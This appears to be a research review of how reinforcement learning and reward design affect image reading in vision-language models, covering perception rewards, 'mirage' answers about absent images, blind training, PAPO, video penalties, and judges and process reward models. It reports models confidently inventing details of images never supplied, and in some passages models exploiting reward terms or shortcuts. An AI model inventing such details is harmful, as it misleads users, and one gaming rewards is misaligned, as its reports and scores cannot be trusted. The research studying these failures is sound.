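Self-reward with one attempt does about as well as the final answer because the attempt, like the final answer, can fail after a correct transcription or succeed after a false one. Averaging several attempts removes some of this noise. In the probability model with $p = 0.5$, $r = 0.4$ and $g = 0$, going from one attempt to four raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.76, an increase about as large as the improvement in the table. Using four attempts requires generating four extra solutions for every response.

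The teacher was very reliable on graphs but less so on Sudoku, perhaps because it sometimes misread the handwritten digits.

The team trained Qwen3-VL-2B on graph colouring with two of these substitutes, and the results were consistent with the correlations. End-to-end accuracy was 18.8% with the answer reward alone and 22.4% with the true perception reward. The teacher reward gave 21.0%, while self-reward with one attempt gave 18.4%, no better than the answer reward alone. The correlation between reward and reading also predicted how much reading would improve across different values of $\alpha$. Developers could therefore check a proposed reward on a small labelled sample before paying for a training run.

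### Beyond puzzles and small models

The gains were smaller on ordinary benchmarks. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on general questions about images and used a 30-billion-parameter VLM to judge its descriptions. Accuracy rose from 27.4% with the answer reward alone to 28.7% on the parts of MathVerse that depend most on the image, and from 24.2% to 25.1% on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions. On HallusionBench it stayed at 63.6%. Rebalancing the loss in supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.3 points on HallusionBench and 1.3 on MMMU-Pro, but not on MathVerse.

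These experiments cannot show whether reward coupling caused the weak improvement in reading on real questions, because those questions have no exact transcription to measure reading against. The puzzles may also exaggerate the imbalance in fine-tuning, since Sudoku typically involves a short transcription followed by a very long search for a solution, and not every question about an image does. Both models also have only about 2 billion parameters.

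Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, looked for the same asymmetry on 17 ordinary benchmarks. For each question a model got wrong, they gave it a detailed description of the image written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6-Luna. The share it then answered correctly is its *perceptual headroom*. To find its *reasoning headroom*, they gave the stronger models the weaker model's own description and counted how many of its errors the stronger models corrected.

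In Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, reinforcement learning tended to help less on benchmarks where better perception could raise scores more, and to help more where stronger reasoning could fix a larger share of the correctable errors. With GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 30.3% to 37.1% on MATH-Vision, but only from 24.8% to 25.7% on PerceptionBench, a test of fine visual detail. The smaller model gained 4.6 points on MATH-Vision and lost 1.4 on PerceptionBench. This counts against the idea that rewarding correct answers will automatically improve reading wherever reading is the main weakness.

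The model being trained also matters. On MME, a broad test of perception and cognition, both Qwen models had more reasoning headroom, while Gemma-3-27B had far more perceptual headroom. On MathVista, which is meant to test mathematical reasoning, perceptual headroom was larger for all four models in the study.

Yang and colleagues' results are less encouraging about perception rewards as a remedy. A method that combines self-reward with the answer reward beat GRPO on average, by 1.4 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. But giving its perception reward more weight did not consistently bring larger gains on the benchmarks where perception had more room to improve. The puzzle experiments showed that a reward based on one attempt per description is noisy, so a more accurate one might do better.

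Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, give a somewhat different account of what reinforcement learning changes. They compared models from three public training recipes before training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Average benchmark scores rose at each stage, but a separate measure of vision did not. This measure counted the questions a model answered correctly with the image but wrongly when a black image replaced it. After reinforcement learning, the models paid more attention to the image while reasoning, mainly in their middle and late layers. Freezing those layers removed most of the gains, while freezing the early layers, which handle simple visual processing, mattered much less. Reinforcement learning may therefore improve how models use visual information without improving their ability to extract it from the image.

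Larger models still have much to gain from better reading. In *From Seeing to Thinking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 label Qwen3-VL-8B's errors on three sets of visual mathematics problems. Claude attributed 86.9% of the wrong answers to perception. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on a mix of perception and reasoning data raised its MathVista score to 75.9%, compared with 73.8% for reasoning data alone. The perception data consists of questions about details such as reflections or faded paint, which are hard to answer without reading the image correctly.

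## Correct answers without an image

A model can misread an image and still answer correctly, which weakens the link between reward and reading. The link is even weaker on many benchmark questions, because a model can answer them correctly without the image. An answer-level reward then gives full credit to a response even if every statement it makes about the image is false. Several 2026 experiments measured how well models score without the image. One also found that the same reward improves reading when a question can be answered only by reading the image.

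### Describing images that do not exist

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models by asking about images without attaching any. The paper uses *mirage* to mean a model describing the missing image with no sign of doubt. Its test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. The models, all from 2025, included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 judged the responses, and on average the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

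The descriptions were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image. It named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or declined. Its most common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma.

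The rates depend on the prompt. When the team added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. In the companies' own chat interfaces, models noticed the missing image more often, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment. The problem predates these models. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, o3 answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time.

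Many answers based on mirages are correct. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and up to 99% on the medical benchmarks.

Those percentages include lucky guesses, which a model can make with or without an image. Subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both scores gives a fairer figure. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks, assuming five answer options on the first two and four on the third.

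| Benchmark | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |

Without images, GPT-5.1 kept about half of its accuracy above chance. Gemini 3 Pro kept less. It correctly answered 32% of the MicroVQA questions without images and 68.8% with them, which conflicts with the paper's statement that text contributed more than the image for every model and benchmark. Correcting for guessing matters even more for weak models. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B seems to keep 83% of its accuracy without images on BLINK, a test of basic visual skills, but only 27% after this correction.

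In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model, on 100,000 training questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On a held-out test, the model beat every frontier model they compared it with and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had trained on the benchmark's own style of question, which the frontier models may not have done, so the result is better evidence of how much the questions give away than of the other models' skill. Some of its explanations were also indistinguishable from the reference explanations, so a judge reading only the text might have passed them.

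GPT-5.1's accuracy without images fell on all three benchmarks in the table, and in 23 of 30 subject areas of MMMU-Pro, when the prompt stated that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model that behaves as if it can see uses patterns that it does not use when told to guess. They tested only one model this way, and the new prompt also asked for a written reason, so the evidence for two separate modes is weak. Benchmark designers often ask models to guess in order to find questions that need no image, and the drop means that this check will miss some of them.

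The group's filter removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It left 23% to 26% of the questions in each of the three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's MicroVQA score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But the filter also removes some questions that need the image, because models can guess correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions.

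### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the standard training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the right answer. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in loss between the two is

$$I(A;V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V),$$

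where $A$ is the answer, $V$ the image, $Q$ the question and $H$ the uncertainty that remains. This is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the wording of a question nearly settles its answer, a model loses almost nothing by ignoring the picture. Training data also rarely include a missing or wrong image, so the loss never teaches a model to decline.

To measure the effect, the group showed models 1,000 questions with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. Ten open-weight models treated the three unsuitable images as if they supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases. These rates are probably too high, because the AI judge overcounted mirages in a check against human labels. A judge that is given only the response, like the one in *Mirage* and *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), produces higher rates on unrelated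 images, because it also counts accurate descriptions of the wrong picture as mirages.

When the group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on correct answers, using only questions with the right images, its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but its mirage rate also rose, from 45% to 96%. Adding blank and wrong images, with a refusal as the target, cut the mirage rate to 6%, but the model then refused 22% of the questions it should have answered. With the group's full method, most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the same kind as the right ones. A model has to read a chest X-ray to notice that it doesn't fit the question, whereas it can reject a blank image without reading it.

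*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) argues that the term covers two failures. A model may answer from habits of language, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open models to recognize responses that closely matched what the model wrote without the image. The best classifiers compared matched pairs of examples. In one set of tests, they were right at least 96% of the time on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions whose text gives little away. The researchers interpret this as a sign of false internal images, which cleaning up the questions would not remove, but they leave the causal test to later work.

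### Learning to answer image questions without images

These findings concern finished models and supervised training. Ye and colleagues tested what reinforcement learning on answers teaches when the images carry no information. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four versions of Geometry3K, the set of geometry problems used for Perception-R1: one with the real diagrams, one with captions in their place, one with no images, and one with a plain gray canvas. They then tested every model on the same 601 problems.

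| Training images | Accuracy with real test images | Share of the real-image gain | Accuracy with gray test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.5% | – | 9.0% |
| Real diagrams | 41.3% | 100% | 10.9% |
| Captions | 34.6% | 72% | 11.4% |
| None | 31.2% | 57% | 10.5% |
| Gray canvas | 30.0% | 52% | 10.4% |

Training without any visual information (*blind training*) therefore gave more than half the benefit of ordinary training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on gray canvases gave 78% of the benefit (95% interval: 64% to 92%). Some of the gain could have come from learning to state answers in the expected form, but blind training still gave 51% to 54% of the benefit on the 497 problems where the untrained 3-billion-parameter model already did this.

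The last column of the table shows that the trained models need images at test time. Although they saw no diagrams during training, they became better at using them. This fits Xiao and colleagues' error counts, which show that models learned to make better use of the same readings.

To see which visual skills had changed, Ye and colleagues built pairs of images that differ in one fact. Both images come with the same question but have different correct answers, and a model scores only if it gets both right. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice, so it scores zero. In one set of pairs, a mark shows the model which point to read. In another, the question only names a point on a coordinate plot, and the model has to find it.

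The 3-billion-parameter model improved by 14.3 percentage points on marked points after training with real diagrams and by 13.8 after training with gray canvases. On named points, it gained 1.8 percentage points with real diagrams, too little to distinguish from zero, and lost 2.8 with gray canvases. The larger model gained 3.5 percentage points on named points after training with real diagrams, a small but statistically significant improvement.

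After longer training, the smaller model was worse at finding points. In two runs of 400 steps with real images, its accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to about 44% and 45%. Its accuracy at finding named points rose slightly by step 100 and then fell to about 41% in both runs, below the untrained model's 45.5%. Ye and colleagues call this *grounding corrosion*. Unlike the shorter runs, these also trained the vision encoder and used an unfiltered set of problems, so we can't tell whether the length of training caused the decline.

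The errors were consistent across models. Three models trained separately on gray canvases each failed to solve 45 to 51 named-point pairs that the untrained model had solved. All three failed on the same 40 individual questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. In 29 of those cases, at least one model trained on real diagrams also gave that answer. GRPO cannot correct a misreading that every response in a group shares, and these models evidently share many misreadings.

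### Scenes that require finding the target

Ye and colleagues then kept the algorithm and changed the questions. Each training scene shows 8 or 12 labelled points on a coordinate grid, and a typical question asks for the $x$-coordinate of the point with the smallest $y$-coordinate. In one scene that point is K8, at $(-1, -1)$, so the answer is −1. In the paired scene, K8 has moved to $(6, -1)$, so it is still the lowest point but the answer is now 6.

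The question doesn't name K8, so the model must find the lowest point before it can read the coordinate. Ye and colleagues call this *discovery*. Other pairs change which point is lowest, or change the picture without changing the answer, so a model can't succeed by changing its answer whenever the image changes. Half of the 2,880 training questions ask for a coordinate like this, and the rest ask for the point's label.

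The pairing affects only the data. GRPO scores each response separately. Half the reward is for the right answer and half is for the right format, and no part of it checks what the model writes about the image. The vision encoder stays frozen.

On new scenes with 20 points, more than any training scene contained, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's discovery accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. The model also improved on two easier kinds of question it had never trained on. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 89% when the question named the point and an arrow marked it, and from 62% to 95% when the question only named it.

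When the team replaced the test images with gray canvases, the trained model's discovery accuracy fell to zero, so it was using the images. When the team instead replaced the training images and tested with real ones, training barely changed discovery accuracy. Training on real images beat training on gray canvases in each of four repetitions, by 35 points on average after 30 steps. Training on gray canvases recovered essentially none of the benefit of training on real images, although it had recovered much of it on Geometry3K.

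A third control kept the images but added a caption to each training question, and the captions often contained enough information to answer without the image. The model earned nearly full reward for correct answers with or without captions, but discovery improved by only 12 points with them, compared with 32 without. Giving the model an easier way to answer removed most of the visual learning, even though the images and the reward were unchanged.

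The probability model from the puzzle experiments explains why these scenes work. Reading the scene correctly almost gives the answer, and a misread point leads to the right coordinate only by coincidence. The reward therefore closely tracks whether the scene was read correctly, so it acts much like a perception-level reward.

GRPO also needs groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Before training, Ye and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each question with the image and 16 without. Only 133 of 46,080 responses without an image were correct. On 92.9% of the questions, the image helped and the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If $p$ is the chance of a right answer, a group of five contains both outcomes with probability

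$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5.$$

This is 92% when $p$ is 0.425, but about 10% when $p$ is 0.02. The scenes were therefore hard enough to require reading but easy enough for the model to sometimes succeed by chance.

These results show that an answer reward can correct perception. They support the claim that it corrects a misreading when the misreading usually leads to a wrong answer and some of the model's responses avoid the misreading. In many geometry problems and multiple-choice questions, a misreading does not usually lead to a wrong answer.

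It is less clear how far the result extends. On an earlier test by Ye and colleagues that involved finding named points, the trained model's accuracy on pairs rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. On marked plots and tables drawn in other styles, its accuracy changed by at most 5.3 points. The discovery tests also limited responses to 32 tokens, so they don't show whether the model would still read better in a long reasoning chain, where many other mistakes can follow a correct reading.

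Training on the special scenes alone lowered accuracy on ordinary image questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. When the scenes made up one third of the data, accuracy on these questions was 51.9%, and discovery still improved by 27.5 points after 30 steps, compared with 33 points for the scenes alone. Training on ordinary data alone raised accuracy to 54.8% but did not improve discovery.

### PAPO rewards dependence on the image

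Instead of rebuilding the questions, developers can reward a model for responses that depend on the image. PAPO, the method with which Wang and colleagues reduced perception errors, does this by comparing two probabilities for the same response. The first is the probability of the response $o$ given the question $q$ and the image $I$. The second replaces the image with a copy, $I_{\text{mask}}$, in which random patches covering about 60% of it are hidden:

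$$r^{\text{prcp}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I)}{\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that hiding most of the image hardly changes how likely the response is, so the model may be working from the text. PAPO adds a term to GRPO that grows as the two distributions move apart:

$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})\big] - \eta_1 H - \eta_2 H_{\text{mask}}.$$

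Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between the distributions, and $\gamma$, usually 0.01 or 0.02, sets its weight. The last two terms keep the model's predictions from becoming too random, with and without the mask.

The new term doesn't check whether the response is true. Suppose the model misreads the March bar as 45 when it is 40, and gives 45 a probability of 0.6 with the full chart and 0.1 with the masked one, a ratio of 6. If it had read 40 with the same two probabilities, the ratio would also be 6. The term applies to every token of every response, even when the answer is wrong. Only the answer reward can favour 40 over 45, and it doesn't when both readings lead to "April".

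The blind-training experiment shows that a model's answers can come to depend much more on the image without the model getting better at reading it. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 8.5 points higher on Geometry3K with real images than with gray ones. After training on gray canvases, the difference was 19.6 points, but the model had become slightly worse at finding named points.

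Wang and colleagues found that a completely black image worked less well than a partial mask because it encouraged the model to attend to the image "regardless of its content". With a partial mask, the model gains by using the details that the mask removes. A model can also exploit the term directly, because the difference between distributions has no upper limit. Training could collapse when the weight was too high or the mask was fully black, and one collapsed model filled its reasoning with unrelated words. At a weight of $\gamma = 0.04$, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 34.4%, compared with 47.9% with GRPO.

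With suitable settings, PAPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average from 58.8% to 61.7%. About three fifths of that gain came from one object-counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. In counting, a misreading nearly always makes the answer wrong, so when PAPO makes the model depend more on the image, the answer reward can train it to read the image more accurately.

### Video models and shuffled frames

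In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) measured how much a model depended on its video input as training progressed. He trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos, with a reward for the answer and a small one for format. At intervals he tested the model on a separate set of five-option questions, first with the normal video and then with its frames in random order. He treated a high share of unchanged answers as a sign that the model was not using the video.

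For the first 16 steps, between 75% and 78% of answers stayed the same. The share rose to about 91% over roughly the next eight steps and stayed there. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve.

Xu then subtracted a penalty, $\lambda$, whenever the model answered correctly and gave the same answer to the shuffled video. With $\lambda = 1$, the share of unchanged answers climbed to 89%, then fell to 67%. With $\lambda = 2$, it settled around 48%. Fifty steps with the penalty brought the share down to 60% if they began before the jump, but left it between 78% and 88% if they began well after it. These results come from one model and one penalty design.

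The jump may partly reflect better answers to questions that don't depend on the order of the frames. Shuffling leaves each frame intact, so the answer to a question about the colour of a car should not change. A model that gets better at such questions will therefore also change its answers less often.

The penalty makes the problem worse. A correct, properly formatted answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer that stays correct when the frames are shuffled earns 0, less than a wrong answer, and with $\lambda = 2$ it earns −1. The model can therefore earn more by answering wrongly when a question doesn't depend on frame order.

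Accuracy fell from 82% without the penalty to 61% and 55% with it. Xu suggests that the penalty mostly removed correct answers that had never depended on watching the video. The share of questions that the model answered correctly only with the frames in order rose from about 4% to 17%, while the share it answered correctly whether or not the frames were in order fell from 78% to 38%. Some of those lost answers were probably shortcuts, as Xu suggests, but others may have been correct readings of a single frame. Testing on paired videos with known answers, like the K8 scenes, could distinguish the two.

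## Judges and process reward models that score the reasoning

PAPO and the shuffled-frame penalty test whether a response depends on the visual input, but neither checks the response's claims about that input. Other developers score the reasoning text, either as a whole or step by step. Scoring the reasoning can penalize a response that reaches the right answer through bad logic, which an answer-level reward cannot do. Whether it also penalizes a misreading depends on what the judge is given and instructed to check.

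### What a check of the logic covers

In the bar chart example, one response misreads March as 45 and then reasons validly from that value to 11%. A judge that checks whether each step follows from earlier steps can pass everything after the misreading, and it can't test the reading itself this way because no step comes before it. A completeness check can also miss the error, because the response gives a value for both months and shows its calculation.

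A judge that receives only text can still catch some misreadings, because a false value may contradict the question or lead to an impossible result. In the circle problem from Xiao and colleagues' experiment, a misread length led Qwen2.5-VL to $x^2 = -189$, which a judge can tell is wrong without seeing the diagram. A judge could not catch the misreading of March as 45 this way, because that value neither contradicts the question nor leads to an impossible result.

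A judge that also receives the image has the evidence it needs, but it may misread the bar too, or accept the value the response stated.

Coherence checks might even discourage correction. If a model writes 45, looks again and corrects the value to 40, its response contradicts itself and repeats a step. A judge that penalizes contradiction and repetition could score that response below one that leaves the error uncorrected. Neither of the next two designs was tested for this.

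### The thinking reward in SophiaVL-R1

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, added a *thinking reward* to GRPO to score the quality of the reasoning. They first had a large VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, grade responses that a smaller model had written during training. The grader received the image, the question and the response, and gave a score between 0 and 1. Its instructions listed five criteria:

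- whether each step follows from the previous one
- whether the methods are valid and the facts correct
- whether there are logical flaws, unsupported assumptions or incorrect steps
- whether the response stays in one language
- whether it avoids repetition and irrelevant steps

None of these directly tests whether the response read the image correctly, although a misreading could count as a wrong fact or an unsupported assumption.

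The team then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to reproduce the scores on about 157,000 of the graded responses. This model supplies the reward during training. The paper describes the model's input as a question and the corresponding thinking process, but does not say whether it includes the image.

The published examples show mixed results. In one problem, two opposite sides of a parallelogram are labelled $3y - 8$ and 10, so $y = 6$. A response mistook the side label for an angle and calculated $y = 22.33$, but chose 6 from the options. It scored 0.2, while a correct solution scored 0.9. But a reader without the diagram could also have marked it down, since nothing leads from 22.33 to 6. In another problem, a response misread how the angles in a figure relate, wrote a false equation, and still scored 0.7.

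To limit the damage from bad scores, Fan and colleagues compare the average thinking reward of right answers, $\mu_c$, with that of wrong answers, $\mu_w$, for each question. If the wrong answers score higher, a weight $\gamma$ reduces the thinking reward for the whole group:

$$\gamma = \min\left(1,\; e^{\mu_c - \mu_w}\right), \qquad R = R_{\text{ans}} + 0.3\,\gamma\, e^{-t/T} R_{\text{think}}.$$

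Here $t$ is the current training step and $T$ the total number, so the thinking reward also fades as training goes on.

This safeguard does little against a coherent misreading. In the earlier group of eight responses to the percentage question, suppose the scorer gives 0.9 to every response with sound inferences and 0.3 to the one that divides by the wrong month. Right answers then average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8, so $\gamma$ stays at 1. The advantages at the start of training are:

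| Response | Number | Answer reward only | With thinking reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 40 and 50, answers 25% | 2 | 1.73 | 1.72 |
| Misreads March as 45, answers 11% | 5 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
| Reads 40 and 50, answers 20% | 1 | −0.58 | −0.91 |

The thinking reward reduces the penalty for the misreading and increases the penalty for a response that read the chart correctly. The average advantage of a correct reading falls from 0.96 to 0.84.

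SophiaVL-R1 nevertheless beat plain GRPO on all seven benchmarks, for instance by 71.3% to 69.9% on MathVista and by 88.5% to 87.2% on ChartQA. With neither the fading nor $\gamma$, the model did worse than plain GRPO on five of the seven, but with the fading alone, it did better on six. The team did not count misreadings, so these scores do not show whether reading improved. On VLRewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses, the trained scorer was right on 46.8% of the hallucination items, compared with 42.1% for the untrained model and about 50% for guessing.

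### The rubric in Genesis

*Genesis* (2026) describes a training method with a more detailed rubric and a judge that works from text. The judge is Qwen3-32B, a language model that does not accept images. Its stated inputs are the response, a criterion, the question and the correct answer. The rubric has three parts, each scored from 0 to 1:

- *Logical validity* is whether the conclusion of each step follows from the preceding premises or results.
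- *Completeness* is how well the response covers the steps of a reference solution.
- *Process consistency* is whether neighbouring steps contradict each other or argue in a circle.

The paper's summary adds that steps should also follow from "visual evidence", but the judge has no image to compare them with.

Completeness is the only part of the rubric that uses any information about the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the reference solution after seeing the image, the question and the answer. The method matches reference steps to response steps in order and averages the similarity of the pairs, counting any unmatched reference step as zero. A response that leaves out an important object therefore loses credit. A wrong value may lower the score only slightly, because "March stands at 45" and "March stands at 40" are almost the same sentence. The puzzle experiments found a similar weakness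 in CLIP similarity, which barely changed when a digit was wrong. Invented details don't lower the completeness score as long as all the reference steps are present.

With the same data and 32-billion-parameter model, training with the rubric beat training with the answer-level reward by 2.2 points on LogicVista, 1.5 on the subquestions of ZeroBench and 1.3 on EMMA, which all test demanding reasoning. On MathVista, MMMU and MMMU-Pro, the gain was about 0.2 points or less. Most of the improvement that *Genesis* reports therefore did not come from the rubric. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.4% with the new training data and the answer-level reward, and to 66.5% with the rubric. On HallusionBench, which tests for false claims about images, the final model scored 74.6%, slightly below the original Qwen3-VL-32B at 75.0%.

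### What VisualPRM missed

Process reward models score individual steps, so they could in principle give the misreading a low score without penalizing the later arithmetic. VisualPRM, an 8-billion-parameter process reward model for problems with images, was trained on automatically generated labels. To label a step, software has a model continue the solution from that point several times and records how often the continuations reach the right answer.

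Such a label measures whether the right answer can still be reached from a step, not whether the step is true. When the question is which month was higher, nearly every continuation from the false reading "March stands at 45" will still reach the correct answer, April. The false reading then gets a high label, and the PRM learns to score it highly.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TIM-PRM*, looked by hand at a random sample of VisualPRM's mistakes. After leaving out steps with faulty labels, they sorted 57 misjudged steps by cause:

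| Cause | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a perception error | 20 | 35.1% |
| Gave a low score to a first step that only restated the problem | 19 | 33.3% |
| Missed an error of knowledge | 8 | 14.0% |
| Gave a low score to a sound final step | 6 | 10.5% |
| Other | 4 | 7.0% |

The low scores for harmless first steps probably come from the labels too, because few continuations succeed on a hard problem even from a good start. Misreadings made up 20 of the 28 cases in which VisualPRM missed an error of perception or knowledge. The sample contains only VisualPRM's mistakes, so it does not show how many misreadings VisualPRM catches. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one missed misreading, in which VisualPRM rewarded a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that did not exist.

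### Planted misreadings with the right answer kept

If a response contains a misreading but ends in the right answer, a judge cannot use the answer to find the error. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested judges on errors that leave the answer correct, as part of M-JudgeBench. They took correct responses to fairly easy questions and had a language model insert one small error into each without changing the final answer. A judge then saw the image and both versions and had to pick the one without the error, so guessing would score 50%. The errors in the 738 pairs are misreadings, faulty logic, or incidental slips such as a misspelling or a miscopied digit.

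| Judge | Misreadings | Faulty logic | Incidental slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 96.8% | 97.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 97.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 95.4% | 76.6% |
| R1-Reward, a specialized judge | 79.8% | 79.0% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8% | 58.4% | 41.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 53.6% | 57.1% | 48.4% |

Large models did very well at detecting misreadings, while two of the 7-billion-parameter models scored close to chance. This gap matters in training because developers often use a small judge to save computation. SophiaVL-R1's scorer started from an even smaller model of the same generation as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but was then trained for scoring.

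The test is easier than judging a response during training because the judge can compare the two versions and look only at the place where they differ, and because the inserted errors do not carry through the reasoning. In one published pair, about a family tree, the altered version lists a woman as a son in its observations but still refers to her as female in its analysis. A judge could spot that contradiction without the image. A natural misreading, like March at 45, is usually consistent with everything that follows it.

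Another part of M-JudgeBench tests whether judges choose a bare correct answer over a full but wrong chain of reasoning. Chen and colleagues built these pairs from questions that all the models supplying responses had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer in 23.3% of pairs, GPT-5 with reasoning in 20.6% and GPT-4.1 in 4.4%. The questions were hard, so the judges may often have been unable to answer them, but random guessing would have scored about 50%. The much lower scores mean that the judges systematically favoured the wrong response with reasoning.

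### TIM-PRM's questions about the image

TIM-PRM tries to keep the response's wording from influencing how the verifier reads the image. The verifier works through the solution one step at a time:

1. It plans what the step needs, such as a look at the image or a check of the arithmetic.
2. If it needs visual information, it sends an open question to a second VLM, which receives the image and the question but not the solution.
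3. It compares the reply with the step and labels the step correct, neutral or incorrect.

For the bar chart, the verifier should ask "What is the value for March?", not "Is March 45?", because the second question suggests an answer. In a published example, the solution sums a product's sales across four stores. The verifier asks for the four values, gets 119, 177, 116 and 159, and confirms the total of 571.

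Kuang and colleagues tested the method on VisualProcessBench, a set of model-written solutions with each step labelled by people. They reported macro-F1, which averages a verifier's performance on correct and incorrect steps, so a verifier can't score well by approving every step. They also measured how well each verifier found the first incorrect step.

| Verifier | Macro-F1, all steps | F1, first incorrect step |
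|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM, 8B | 55.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B without extra training | 61.1 | 17.2 |
| TIM-PRM, 8B | 61.7 | 26.4 |

TIM-PRM was much better at finding where a solution first went wrong, which is the more useful skill against an early misreading. Over all steps, it barely improved on the model it started from. Its first-error score of 26.4 is still low, so it missed or misplaced the first error in most flawed solutions.

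The open questions may not explain these gains. The team did not compare them with leading questions, and the verifier used the tool on only about a fifth of both correct and incorrect steps. Giving ten times more weight to training examples with errors clearly helped, raising the 2-billion-parameter version's macro-F1 from 56.7 to 60.3. That version scored 58.6 when a 2-billion-parameter model answered its questions, 60.7 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 60.3 with a 30-billion-parameter one, so a larger tool did not always help.

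Asking the question independently also does not guarantee an independent reading. Models often repeat the same misreading across separate runs, and two related models could agree on 45 because the bar is hard for both to read.

### EVPV's checklist of visual premises

Asking a separate question for each step takes a lot of compute when a verifier has to compare many long solutions. Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), the method in *Grounding the Score*, reads the image once per problem and uses the result for every solution.

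The model that writes the solution must state which visual fact each step relies on, or that it relies on none. This gives a checklist of visual premises. Separately, a trained extractor lists facts from the image: values, relations such as "parallel", and how parts fit together. A matching function gives each of the $M$ premises a support score $p_j$ between 0 and 1, and the method combines them into a reliability score for the whole solution:

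$$r = \big[(p_1 + \epsilon)(p_2 + \epsilon)\cdots(p_M + \epsilon)\big]^{1/M}.$$

This is a geometric mean, so one unsupported premise sharply lowers the score. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps a single zero from making the product zero. A step verifier also gives each step a reward between −1 and 1. If the step relies on the image, EVPV multiplies that reward by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with $r$. Other steps keep their reward.

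Suppose the response that answers 11% has four steps: reading the March value, reading the April value, subtracting and dividing. The step verifier gives each step a reward of 0.9 because the text is coherent. The extractor finds 40 and 50, so the March premise has almost no support and the gate nearly closes. Because $r$ covers the whole solution, the rewards for both readings fall to about 0, even though the April reading is correct. The subtraction and division steps keep their rewards of 0.9.

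To rank solutions, EVPV rescales each step's reward to between 0 and 1 and takes the geometric mean. A fully correct response scores 0.95 and ranks above the one with the misreading, which scores 0.69. But a response that reads both bars correctly and then divides by the wrong month, a step given a reward of −0.9, scores only 0.46. The misreading lowers the score less than the reasoning error because the gate can make a reward neutral but never negative. For the same reason, the gate also weakens a penalty that the verifier has correctly given to a false reading.

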